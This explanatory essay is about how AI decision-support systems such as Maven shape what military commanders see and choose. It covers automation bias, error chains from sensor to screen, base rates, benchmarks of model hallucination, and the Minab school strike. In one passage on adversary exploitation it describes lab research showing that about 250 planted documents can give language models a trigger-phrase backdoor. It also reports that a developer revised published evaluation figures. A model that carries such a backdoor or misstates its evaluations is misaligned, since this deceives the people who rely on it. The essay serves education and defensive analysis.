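# How AI shapes what commanders see and choose, and how military education can prepare officers for it

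## What AI decision support does in a military headquarters

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces have used these systems for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules, so the same inputs always give the same answer. For example, an officer enters an aircraft's fuel and speed, and the program calculates its range. Newer systems use AI models, trained on large volumes of data, that can pick out vehicles in drone video, summarise reports, rank targets and draft plans. Officers still make the final decision, but software now influences what they see beforehand and which plans they can choose from. This influence is a new subject for professional military education, the schooling of officers from academy to war college.

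For years, public debate about military AI focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review of developments up to September 2024, argued that this focus had overshadowed other uses that might matter more. Most of the uses they could document were in running campaigns and battles, where AI helped detect, check and prioritize targets. They found few details about its use in making strategy. They use the term "decision support" only because it is widely used. They distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps the person using it, when in many instances it appeared to diminish the human role.

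### How a headquarters reaches a decision

A commander has the authority to decide and answers for the result. No commander of a large force can gather the facts and write the plans alone, so staff officers for intelligence, operations, supply and other areas collect information, draft plans and give advice. The US Army's procedure for this is the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way of applying critical and creative thinking, along with doctrine, to a problem. Other armies have their own versions. The American version has seven steps, listed below in the order given by The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks. A "course of action" is one candidate plan that the staff presents to the commander. The river crossing is an invented example.

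| Step | A brigade has orders to cross a river | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | The order arrives and the staff works out how much time it has | Summaries of long orders and reports |
| Mission analysis | The staff establishes what the order requires, what the ground allows and where the enemy is | Sorting sensor data, labelling vehicles, filling the map |
| Course of action development | The staff drafts two or three plans, say a night crossing at a ford and a daylight assault on a bridge | Proposing plans, matching units to tasks |
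| Course of action analysis | The staff war-games each plan, with one officer playing the enemy | Simulations, machine-generated enemy moves |
| Course of action comparison | The staff scores the plans for speed, expected losses and risk | Ranking |
| Course of action approval | The commander picks a plan, alters it or sends the staff back to work | Nothing formal: the choice is the commander's |
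| Orders production | The staff writes orders for the battalions | Drafting text |

Each step builds on the one before. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's experience from operations and training, warns that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors do more and more harm as planning goes on. Suppose that during mission analysis the intelligence officers miss an anti-tank company on the far bank. Both crossing plans will be wrong, the war game will test them against an enemy force without that company, and a commander reading the plans at the sixth step cannot easily tell.

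Writers on AI often use a simpler scheme, the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to explain air combat. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places decision support in the first three phases. The software parses raw intelligence and builds a coherent picture from it, then generates, evaluates and ranks courses of action. The paper argues more broadly that the term "AI" lumps together very different tools, so a fair criticism of one may not apply to another. For example, a headquarters may have an image classifier and a language model on the same screen, but mistaking a lorry for a launcher is a different kind of error from drafting a poor plan.

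*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which also follows Boyd's loop, identifies a risk in the orienting phase, when people interpret the facts. Models trained on historical data may encourage a narrow reading of the situation and reduce the variety of options. The article also says that AI widens the search in the deciding phase, because simulations let a staff examine more scenarios in less time. Both effects could occur together. For example, AI might draft twenty plans, more than a tired staff would write by hand, but all of them might assume that the enemy will defend the same bridge.

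### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented military AI decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for US forces and NATO. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage that nobody had time to watch. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It draws on unpublished Palantir documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

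Maven takes in drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. It also takes in troop records and the state of supplies, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has drawn on many more since. All of this appears on one map. The military calls such a display the common operating picture, which is the shared view of forces, places and events from which a headquarters works. Analysts used to move between disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

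Public demonstrations show roughly how a strike works. A computer-vision model puts a yellow box around a possible target in a live video feed. A user checks the label, selects the target and gets an algorithm's ranked list of the aircraft or other units that could hit it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks a unit, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

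Language models also let officers ask about the battlefield in ordinary words and get answers with proposed courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it goes through the damage reports and produces new lists within minutes. The model that drafts a headquarters' options can change for reasons unrelated to the headquarters. This system used Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon moved in 2026 to remove it in a dispute over the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

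The usual evidence for Maven's value is a comparison repeated by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, in which 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the system to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a large gain, but it compares an exercise with a war and doesn't measure how many of the targets were the right ones. Combat figures come from the war with Iran that began in February 2026. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as putting the total at 13,000 in 38 days. These figures also measure pace, not whether the targets were the right ones. Critics have blamed over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths,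 though AI's part in the bombing of a school in Minab is unclear.

AI decision support has uses beyond targeting. CSET's researchers examined two, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's sorties in the 72-hour cycle that air headquarters follow. They concluded that the main obstacle was accessing the data, not writing the software. Much of what a planner needs sits in slides and in spreadsheets that each unit formats differently, and information that stays there is also missing from the map.

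### Who uses it in 2026

On 9 March 2026 the US deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it its own budget line and a place in the five-year defence plan. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said this is as permanent as a Pentagon programme gets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command was already using the platform by then. Harper puts the number of American users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its listed commands.

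Emelia Probasco, a CSET fellow and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven had no formalised training because it was not yet a programme of record, the status that prompts the services to organise training. If she is right, tens of thousands of people were using the system before anyone had decided what they should know about it.

NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven in the spring of 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The system reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NATO's military headquarters announced this on 30 June, the date given in Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Some accounts date the announcement to August because they follow Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System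 Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which repeated the statement on 12 August. The system is cleared for NATO's classified network and can run models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. It has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*.

Other armed forces have built their own tools. The French Army has a language model for staff officers called Berthier, after Napoleon's chief of staff (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Ukraine's forces share a home-built digital map called Delta, and the American firm Clearview AI has offered them facial recognition. Nadibaidze and colleagues review three systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza after October 2023: Gospel, Lavender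 and Where's Daddy. In press accounts, Gospel proposed buildings as targets, Lavender scored individuals as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy alerted operators when those suspects went home. The Israeli military has disputed parts of those accounts.

### Five terms for what happens between adviser and advised

Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it did not flag. For example, a watch officer might confirm the label "missile launcher" on a fuel lorry without opening the image, or overlook a tank column that the software left unmarked.

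Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice they should have followed. A supply officer who remembers one bad forecast, for example, might reject the next one, which is sound, and send the ammunition to the wrong brigade. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, complained of peers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Their reluctance is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the machine's advice would have been better than the slides.

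Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer people see to pull their later judgements towards it. For example, a staff reads a machine estimate of 400 defenders, then receives patrol reports that point to 900, but settles on 550.

Option framing is how the selection, order and wording of options, and the choice of default, affect a decision. A commander may be more likely to cross a river at a ford when that option is listed first and described as preserving 80 per cent of the force than when it is listed third with a warning of 20 per cent losses, although both descriptions mean the same outcome.

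Calibrated reliance means following advice as often as its accuracy in the situation justifies. For example, if a targeting cell's software has nearly always labelled vehicles correctly in open desert but has been less reliable in towns, the cell accepts its labels after a quick look in the desert and requires a second source in a town. If the cell trusted the software moderately everywhere, it would waste time in the desert and make mistakes in the town.

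### Choosing within limits that software set

Cognitive warfare is an opponent's deliberate effort to change how people and institutions perceive, decide and act. For example, an enemy might set out dummy launchers so that a classifier fills the map with false targets. "Cognitive contestation" is a looser term with no settled definition. A workable definition is the struggle over what a commander perceives and considers, in which the tool, its designers, the commander's own habits and an opponent all have influence. Unlike cognitive warfare, contestation in this sense needs no enemy. If a programmer sorts strike options by speed, the fastest weapon comes first on every screen, and over some months the officers who use those screens may come to think of it as the normal choice, even though nobody intended to influence them.

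In NATO's version of Maven, a member country can supply an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that a tag in the image's data can now keep it from appearing in targeting work at all, "so you can't even make the mistake anymore". This protects the country's wishes better than relying on people to remember them, but a targeting officer may not know the image exists. If the image shows families moving into a building, the officer could approve a strike on the building without seeing that evidence.

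Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Iran campaign, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if they do, the central difficulty remains that software may limit their choices through the objects it labels, the units it ranks highest and the three plans it drafts. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, similarly argues in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) that AI differs from earlier military technology because it affects how people generate and evaluate alternatives.

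Commanders have always chosen within limits set by other people. Even with an all-human staff, a general sees a map that captains filled in and picks from plans that majors wrote, and those officers leave things out through fatigue, habit or a wish to please. Software should therefore be compared with real staffs, not an ideal one. But a commander can ask a major why a route was dropped, and after a year together knows what that major tends to overlook. Staffs also differ, so one headquarters may catch what another missed, whereas a single platform with the same default settings can repeat an omission in every command that uses it. An officer can object to a missing option only after noticing that it is missing, and an "approve" button does not help the officer notice.

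## Checking the picture that AI presents

The common operating picture is the product of six steps, though it looks like a view of the ground: collection, detection, combination of sources, ranking, summary and display. Each step can drop something true or add something false, and later steps work from the result. An officer who knows the steps can ask about them one at a time, which is easier than judging whether the whole picture is right.

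*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that commanders ask what a system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operator understands the output. The title alludes to Croesus, the ancient king who asked an oracle whether he should attack Persia. The oracle correctly replied that he would destroy a great empire, but Croesus did not ask which empire it meant, and his attack destroyed his own.

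### From sensor to screen

In the river-crossing example, the brigade's intelligence officers are looking for an anti-tank company on the far bank. At the collection step, a drone films only where it flies, cloud hides the ground from ordinary cameras, and a satellite image captures one moment. The data may therefore omit the far bank or show it only as it was days earlier. An old time stamp or a hole in the coverage map would reveal the problem, if the officer can find either. The officer should ask when a sensor last observed the spot and which parts of the area no sensor has covered. Records of fixed sites also go out of date. The school that a missile hit at Minab had been inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

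Next, software looks for objects in what the sensors collected. A computer-vision model learns from labelled examples, at least four million of them in Maven's case, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. It may do badly where the ground differs from those examples. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which would not necessarily find them in Russia or Germany because the landscapes look so different. Operators can sometimes see performance drop, but not always. One warning sign is a vehicle count that jumps when snow falls or when the force moves from farmland into a town. The officer should ask whether anyone has tested the model on this kind of ground, in this season and with this sensor.

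Even a correct detection can mislead if people read too much into it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 US raid on Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near Barisha, Syria. Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle, and a ground commander then called in an attack. A farm worker and two friends were in the vehicle. The attack killed the friends, and the worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected the worker's claim. Detecting a vehicle does not establish who is in it, so an officer should ask what the software detected and what people inferred from that.

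At the combination step, software determines which reports refer to the same object. It may show one launcher filmed by two drones as two launchers, or two launchers parked together as one. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. That saves a lot of work, but it may also remove a crude check. When two separate systems showed different numbers of tanks, an analyst could see that something was wrong. A single system may resolve the difference before anyone sees it. Symbols that jump about, or vanish when one sensor goes offline, suggest a bad match. It helps to ask which sensors contributed to a symbol, and whether any sensor covered the same place and detected nothing. Reports that nothing was detected are easy to lose because the map has no object to attach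 them to.

Ranking can hide things in a different way. If the software has found 300 possible launchers and the screen has room for 20, the other 280 are still in the system, but a busy officer may never see them. If the list is sorted by confidence, vehicles in open ground will be near the top because they are easy to photograph, and a well-hidden anti-tank company will be much lower. Officers should be suspicious if the top 20 entries all look alike. They can ask what the list is sorted by, sort it by something else and read a few entries from the bottom. The order in which plans are listed can sway the choice between them in the same way.

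Then a language model may turn the reports into a paragraph. Suppose a patrol wrote, "Heard what may have been tracked vehicles before dawn, did not see them." A summary might read, "Tracked vehicles are active on the far bank." The summary omits the time of day and presents an uncertain sound as fact. Nothing in the new sentence looks wrong, but a summary without any "may" or "reportedly" is a clue when the reports were full of them. The officer needs to know which report supports the sentence and exactly what that report said.

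The last step is display. Besides the yellow boxes around possible targets, Maven shows blue boxes, which mark either friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to *Project Maven*. Ground without a box could also be ambiguous, because sensors may have searched it and found nothing, or nobody may have searched it. The display can also hide a sighting's age if it uses the same symbol for a five-hour-old sighting as for a five-minute-old one. A good test is to ask whether the screen would look different if the feed had stopped an hour ago. If it wouldn't, the officer cannot rely on it without checking the times.

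### When "90 per cent accurate" means mostly wrong

Suppose the town across the river has 1,000 buildings, 50 of them in military use. A detector finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not military | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 140 buildings, and only 45 of them, or 32 per cent, are military. About two in three flags are wrong.

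The 90 per cent figure is accurate, but it is the chance that the detector will flag a military building. A commander looking at a flagged building needs to know the chance that it is military. That chance is much lower because civilian buildings are so common. The detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 950 civilian buildings, or 95, and correctly flags 90 per cent of the 50 military ones, or 45.

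Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The detector is right about 900 of the 1,000 buildings, again 90 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 950, or 95 per cent, but would find no military buildings.

Even when the detector stays the same, the share of its flags that are right depends on the base rate, which is the share of buildings in the area that are military. In a garrison district where 500 of the 1,000 buildings are military, the detector would flag 450 of those and 50 others, so 90 per cent of its flags would be right. In a quiet town where 5 of the 1,000 buildings are military, only about 4 per cent of its flags would be right. A unit that learned to trust the detector in the garrison district could therefore make serious mistakes in the quiet town.

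An officer who hears a single accuracy figure should ask for three numbers: the share of real targets that the detector finds, the share of other things it wrongly flags, and the base rate, which is the share of all the things it scans in the unit's area that are real targets. The base rate is often a guess. A more direct check is to pick about 30 flags at random, have people investigate them by other means, and count how many are real targets.

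The best-known public figures for Maven's accuracy are out of date because the software has since changed a great deal. In 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The figures did not include a false-alarm rate, so readers could not work out from them what share of Maven's identifications were correct. No comparable figures for the 2026 system appear to be public.

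More recent writing on Maven doesn't establish how accurate it is. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) argues that computer vision is mature and describes models that outperform people at detection. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, but the paper is advocacy and gives no accuracy rates. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the system's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Strikes and civilian deaths there rose after Maven arrived. Policy changes also contributed to the rise, as Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes in its summary of Shabibi's investigation, and more strikes can mean more deaths however accurate the software is. The Somali record therefore counts against claims that Maven has made targeting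 safer, but it does not establish that Maven caused the deaths.

### One report counted three times

Suppose the staff thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the anti-tank company is in a particular orchard. A report then arrives that would be three times as likely if the company were there as if it were not. The report triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 per cent.

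A second report of the same strength, from someone who looked separately, triples the odds again to 9 to 4, or 69 per cent. A third such report raises them to 27 to 4, or 87 per cent, at which point a commander might well change the crossing plan.

But suppose all three reports come from one drone clip. The drone unit reports a possible launcher. An allied liaison officer watches the same clip and sends a message about it. An intelligence summary, written that evening from both, mentions a launcher in the orchard. The second and third reports add no evidence, because they would exist whether or not the drone operator was right. The probability is still 43 per cent, so the company is more likely to be somewhere else.

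Staffs made this mistake long before computers, but fused displays can make it harder to notice. On paper, a careful reader might spot the copying from an odd phrase or grid reference that the three reports share. A fused display may reduce the three reports to one symbol with the note "3 sources". If the software also multiplies the odds by three for each matching report, it will arrive at 87 per cent. A language model's summary of the map could then look like a fourth source.

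If confidence rises when no sensor has taken a new look, that is a strong sign of copying. So is agreement on a detail that no observer could have judged exactly. The officer has to trace each report to the person or sensor that made the observation, because counting reports does not show whether they are independent. Reports are often only partly independent, for instance when two analysts have judged the same image separately. Their agreement helps to rule out a careless reading, but not a bad image, so the true figure would fall somewhere between 43 and 87 per cent.

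### What a confidence score means

Displays often attach a number or a colour to a detection. An officer can safely read "90%" as a nine in ten chance that a building is military only if someone has checked the scores against results under similar conditions. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the detections scored at 90% turn out to be right.

The town example shows how a score can mislead. Suppose a developer tests the detector on images in which half of the buildings are military, and 90 per cent of its flags are right. The developer can honestly print "90%" beside each flag, but in the town only 32 per cent of flags are right.

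The score may also cover only one step. A detector's score of 90 per cent may be its confidence that an object is a truck, not that the truck belongs to the enemy or is still there. If each of the six steps from collection to display were 90 per cent reliable, and their errors were independent, all six would be correct only about 53 per cent of the time. In practice, later steps sometimes catch earlier errors, but a high score at one step does not guarantee that the final picture is correct.

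Pierson, who wants much wider use of computer vision, concedes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty. Where doctrine is missing, a unit can keep its own record of how often detections prove correct. If people check 100 detections that scored about 90 per cent and confirm only 60, the unit should treat a 90 per cent score in that place as a 60 per cent chance of being correct until conditions change.

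### Fluent answers and guesses

A language model's prose comes without a confidence score, and a guess can read as smoothly as a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often leading models guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and a model can answer or decline each one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which describes the current version, defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that a model gave a wrong answer half the time when it did not produce the right one, not that half of all its answers were false.

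The table shows how four leading models did on that version in autumn 2026, per 100 questions. Some of the numbers are calculated from the firm's net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65 | about 17 | about 18 | 50% |
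| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | about 12 | about 9 | about 57% |

The Gemini and Opus rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model.

Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, but officers have more reason to check its answers than Argon's. About 13 per cent of Fable 5.2's definite answers are wrong, against about 4 per cent of Argon's. However, Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. The better model for a headquarters depends on whether a missing answer or a false one would do more harm. In a list of bridges that can carry a tank, a missing answer is safer because staff can see that they still need to check the bridge.

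These figures don't predict how often a military summary will be wrong. The questions test recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, whereas a headquarters tool usually works from reports it has been given. The firm also removed questions that had become too easy, so the test is harder than everyday use. In a headquarters too, however, a better model can still guess often, and readers can't tell from its wording when it is guessing.

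The numbers also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51 per cent for Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high. A staff therefore needs to know which model and setting it is using, and to ask again after each update. It should also ask who measured the rate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that, after the launch, OpenAI changed some of the evaluation figures it had published for Astra.

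### How an opponent can exploit the chain

The errors described so far are accidental, but an opponent can also cause them deliberately, and some military writers treat this as part of cognitive warfare. In *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, Davitch defines "defensive cognitive warfare" as protecting friendly forces from an adversary's attempts to distort perception, disorient judgment and degrade decision-making. Davitch argues that US doctrine has left this defensive side undefined.

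An enemy can use decoys and camouflage to attack the start of the chain. Good evidence shows that they work, though much of it concerns people rather than AI. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial in which engineers trained a detection system on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed the Marines laughing under the box, but the system had learned what walking people look like. The trial used an early system, and newer models may well do better.

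Decoys also complicate the advice to look for independent sources. Three drones from three units might photograph the same wooden launcher from different sides. The units' reports would agree, even though nobody copied them, because they all show the same decoy. Their agreement should therefore only slightly raise the odds that the launcher is real. A better third source would be a sensor that the decoy was not built to fool, such as one that detects heat or radio signals.

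Combining sources can make a false report look confirmed. An opponent can plant a story with an informant, post it online and let an ally's analysts pick it up, so that the same lie reaches the headquarters by three routes and officers may mistake it for three independent reports. The method is older than AI. A newer fear is that language models will let an opponent produce many differently worded versions with almost no effort, which would remove the shared phrases that used to reveal copying.

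Corrupted data could also do damage earlier, while a model is learning. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in laboratory tests that about 250 planted documents were enough to give language models of several sizes a hidden fault that made them produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase. There appears to be no public case of an opponent doing this to a military system in the field, although a successful attack might well stay secret.

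A model can also fail without the enemy having access to it. Pierson warns that opponents modify their equipment and use deception, so a model trained on a fixed set of images can soon become obsolete. An enemy that welds new screens onto its vehicles to stop drones may also confuse a classifier by accident. A sudden fall in detections could then mean that the enemy has left or that it now looks different.

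Too much suspicion is also dangerous, because an opponent can deceive a staff by making it doubt accurate information. A staff persuaded that its map is full of fakes may ignore real tanks.

### A picture that ages while the staff decides

Even an honest and accurate picture goes out of date. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) apply this point to the "cognitive environment", their term for people's beliefs, relationships and flows of information. They use an extended version of Boyd's loop that begins with the observer's existing dispositions and ends with the consequences of the action. In the usual account, a commander learns from one turn of the loop and adjusts in the next. Murray and his colleagues argue that AI now makes the environment change faster, so that it shifts during a single turn. What the staff observed at the start may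 therefore no longer hold by the time anyone acts.

For example, a staff might find on Monday that people in a town trust the mayor, and plan to ask the mayor to announce an evacuation on Thursday. On Tuesday, a false video of the mayor spreads. The plan then fails, even though it follows correctly from Monday's picture. Taking longer to plan would not have helped, and Murray and colleagues say that a slower process risks missing the chance to act.

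In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a different division of work between machines and commanders. Machines would observe, orient and carry out orders at their own speed, within limits the commander sets, and would sample the environment far more often than people can. The commander would supervise throughout and take direct control at the moment of decision. They reject handing that decision to machines because nobody would then be accountable for the use of force.

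This is a proposal, and the two essays report no trial of it. More frequent sampling would help with the staff's Monday picture but not with the wooden launcher, because a decoy that looks real to the camera once will look real at every refresh, and staff could mistake the repeated images for independent confirmation. If machines handle orientation, a commander who takes control only at the decision would also be choosing based on an interpretation that software had already made. Any limits the commander sets in advance can guard only against problems the commander foresaw.

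### The case for letting machines look first

Pierson argues that the greater danger is too little use of AI. In October 1962, human photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba, which gave President Kennedy thirteen days to act. Pierson says sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War system handled in a year, so most of it would go unexamined if people had to look first. Pierson wants machines to search the imagery first by default, with people searching by hand only when they can justify it.

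The town example supports part of this argument. If an analyst needs one minute per building, checking all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours, and few people would be as alert in the last hour as in the first. Checking the 140 flagged buildings would take 2 hours and 20 minutes and would cover 45 of the 50 military buildings. Since only 32 per cent of the flagged buildings are military, the list is very poor for choosing targets but very good for deciding where to look. Disputes over such detectors are often about which of these uses people will make of the list.

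Software is also well suited to noticing change. It can compare today's image of every road in a province with last month's and mark the differences, which people do badly because the work is dull. Pierson describes an automated system that kept track of a container ship after indicators had marked it as suspicious. Repeated observation can also expose deception. A person who sees one photograph of a wooden launcher may be fooled, but a system with six weeks of images could show that the launcher has never moved, left tracks or received a fuel truck.

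These benefits depend on how people use the time they save. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Machine-first detection could give the headquarters a better picture than an unaided staff would have if it uses the 14 saved hours to check flags, but wrong flags will pile up if it uses them to process six more towns.

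Pierson's default also leaves a gap, because five of the 860 buildings that the detector did not flag are military. If nobody searches unflagged buildings without a special reason, nobody will find those five, and the headquarters will never learn how much its detector misses. Random checks in one town would reveal little, since a sample of 100 unflagged buildings would on average contain fewer than one of the five. A force would have to pool checks from many towns and continue them even after months of finding almost nothing.

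## The Minab school strike: where the checks failed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during classes. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and American targeting data still listed it as part of the base.

Most public knowledge of the cause comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the US at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). It had still not released the findings on 26 November, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Any reconstruction is therefore provisional, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

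Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. O'Connor gives the lowest, 156, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Michigan Public said at least 165. In a July letter published by OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office, several UN rapporteurs gave at least 168, based on information they had received. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died (Reuters, 2026), which is more than the later counts of children. The later totals are mostly lower, but the Associated Press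 (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead.

### A building that stayed military in the database

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, describes how the building changed between 2013 and 2016, when it stopped being part of the naval base. A fence went up, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to US Central Command, still coded the building as military. Officers at Central Command reportedly worked out the strike coordinates from that data without checking it against newer images.

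The New York Times (2026) gave one possible reason for the neglect. The agency had historically given Iran's navy lower priority than China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. President Trump then made the navy a leading target of the war, so planners suddenly needed files that had probably received little attention for years.

Staff using a slower process without AI missed this mistake for about ten years. They reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery in use was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the building was separated from the base. If both dates are right, the imagery should have shown a separate site, so its age cannot fully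 explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely, or the people who looked trusted the label.

A better-educated officer would have had a fair chance of catching the error. Asking when anyone last confirmed what a building is used for takes no technical skill, and the school had a website. But someone has to ask that about each building, well before the list reaches a commander who is approving hundreds of targets at once.

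### The analyst's note

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

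More time would have helped little at this step. A patient reviewer working without AI would have opened the target record, found no note and moved on, because nothing in the record pointed to the other tool. Software that searched both systems might well have found the note in the other tool.

Education could have helped both the analyst and the targeting officers. The analyst might have pressed until somebody changed the target record, and a targeting officer who knew which databases do not feed the map might have asked for a search of them. But connecting the databases is the better fix, because a force that relies on officers to remember which ones are not connected will lose notes again.

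### Warnings, and reviews that shared one source

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, people knew that the files were old, and somebody decided to go ahead anyway. AI may have played no part in that decision. If officials bypassed the re-checking for lack of time, a slower campaign might have allowed it.

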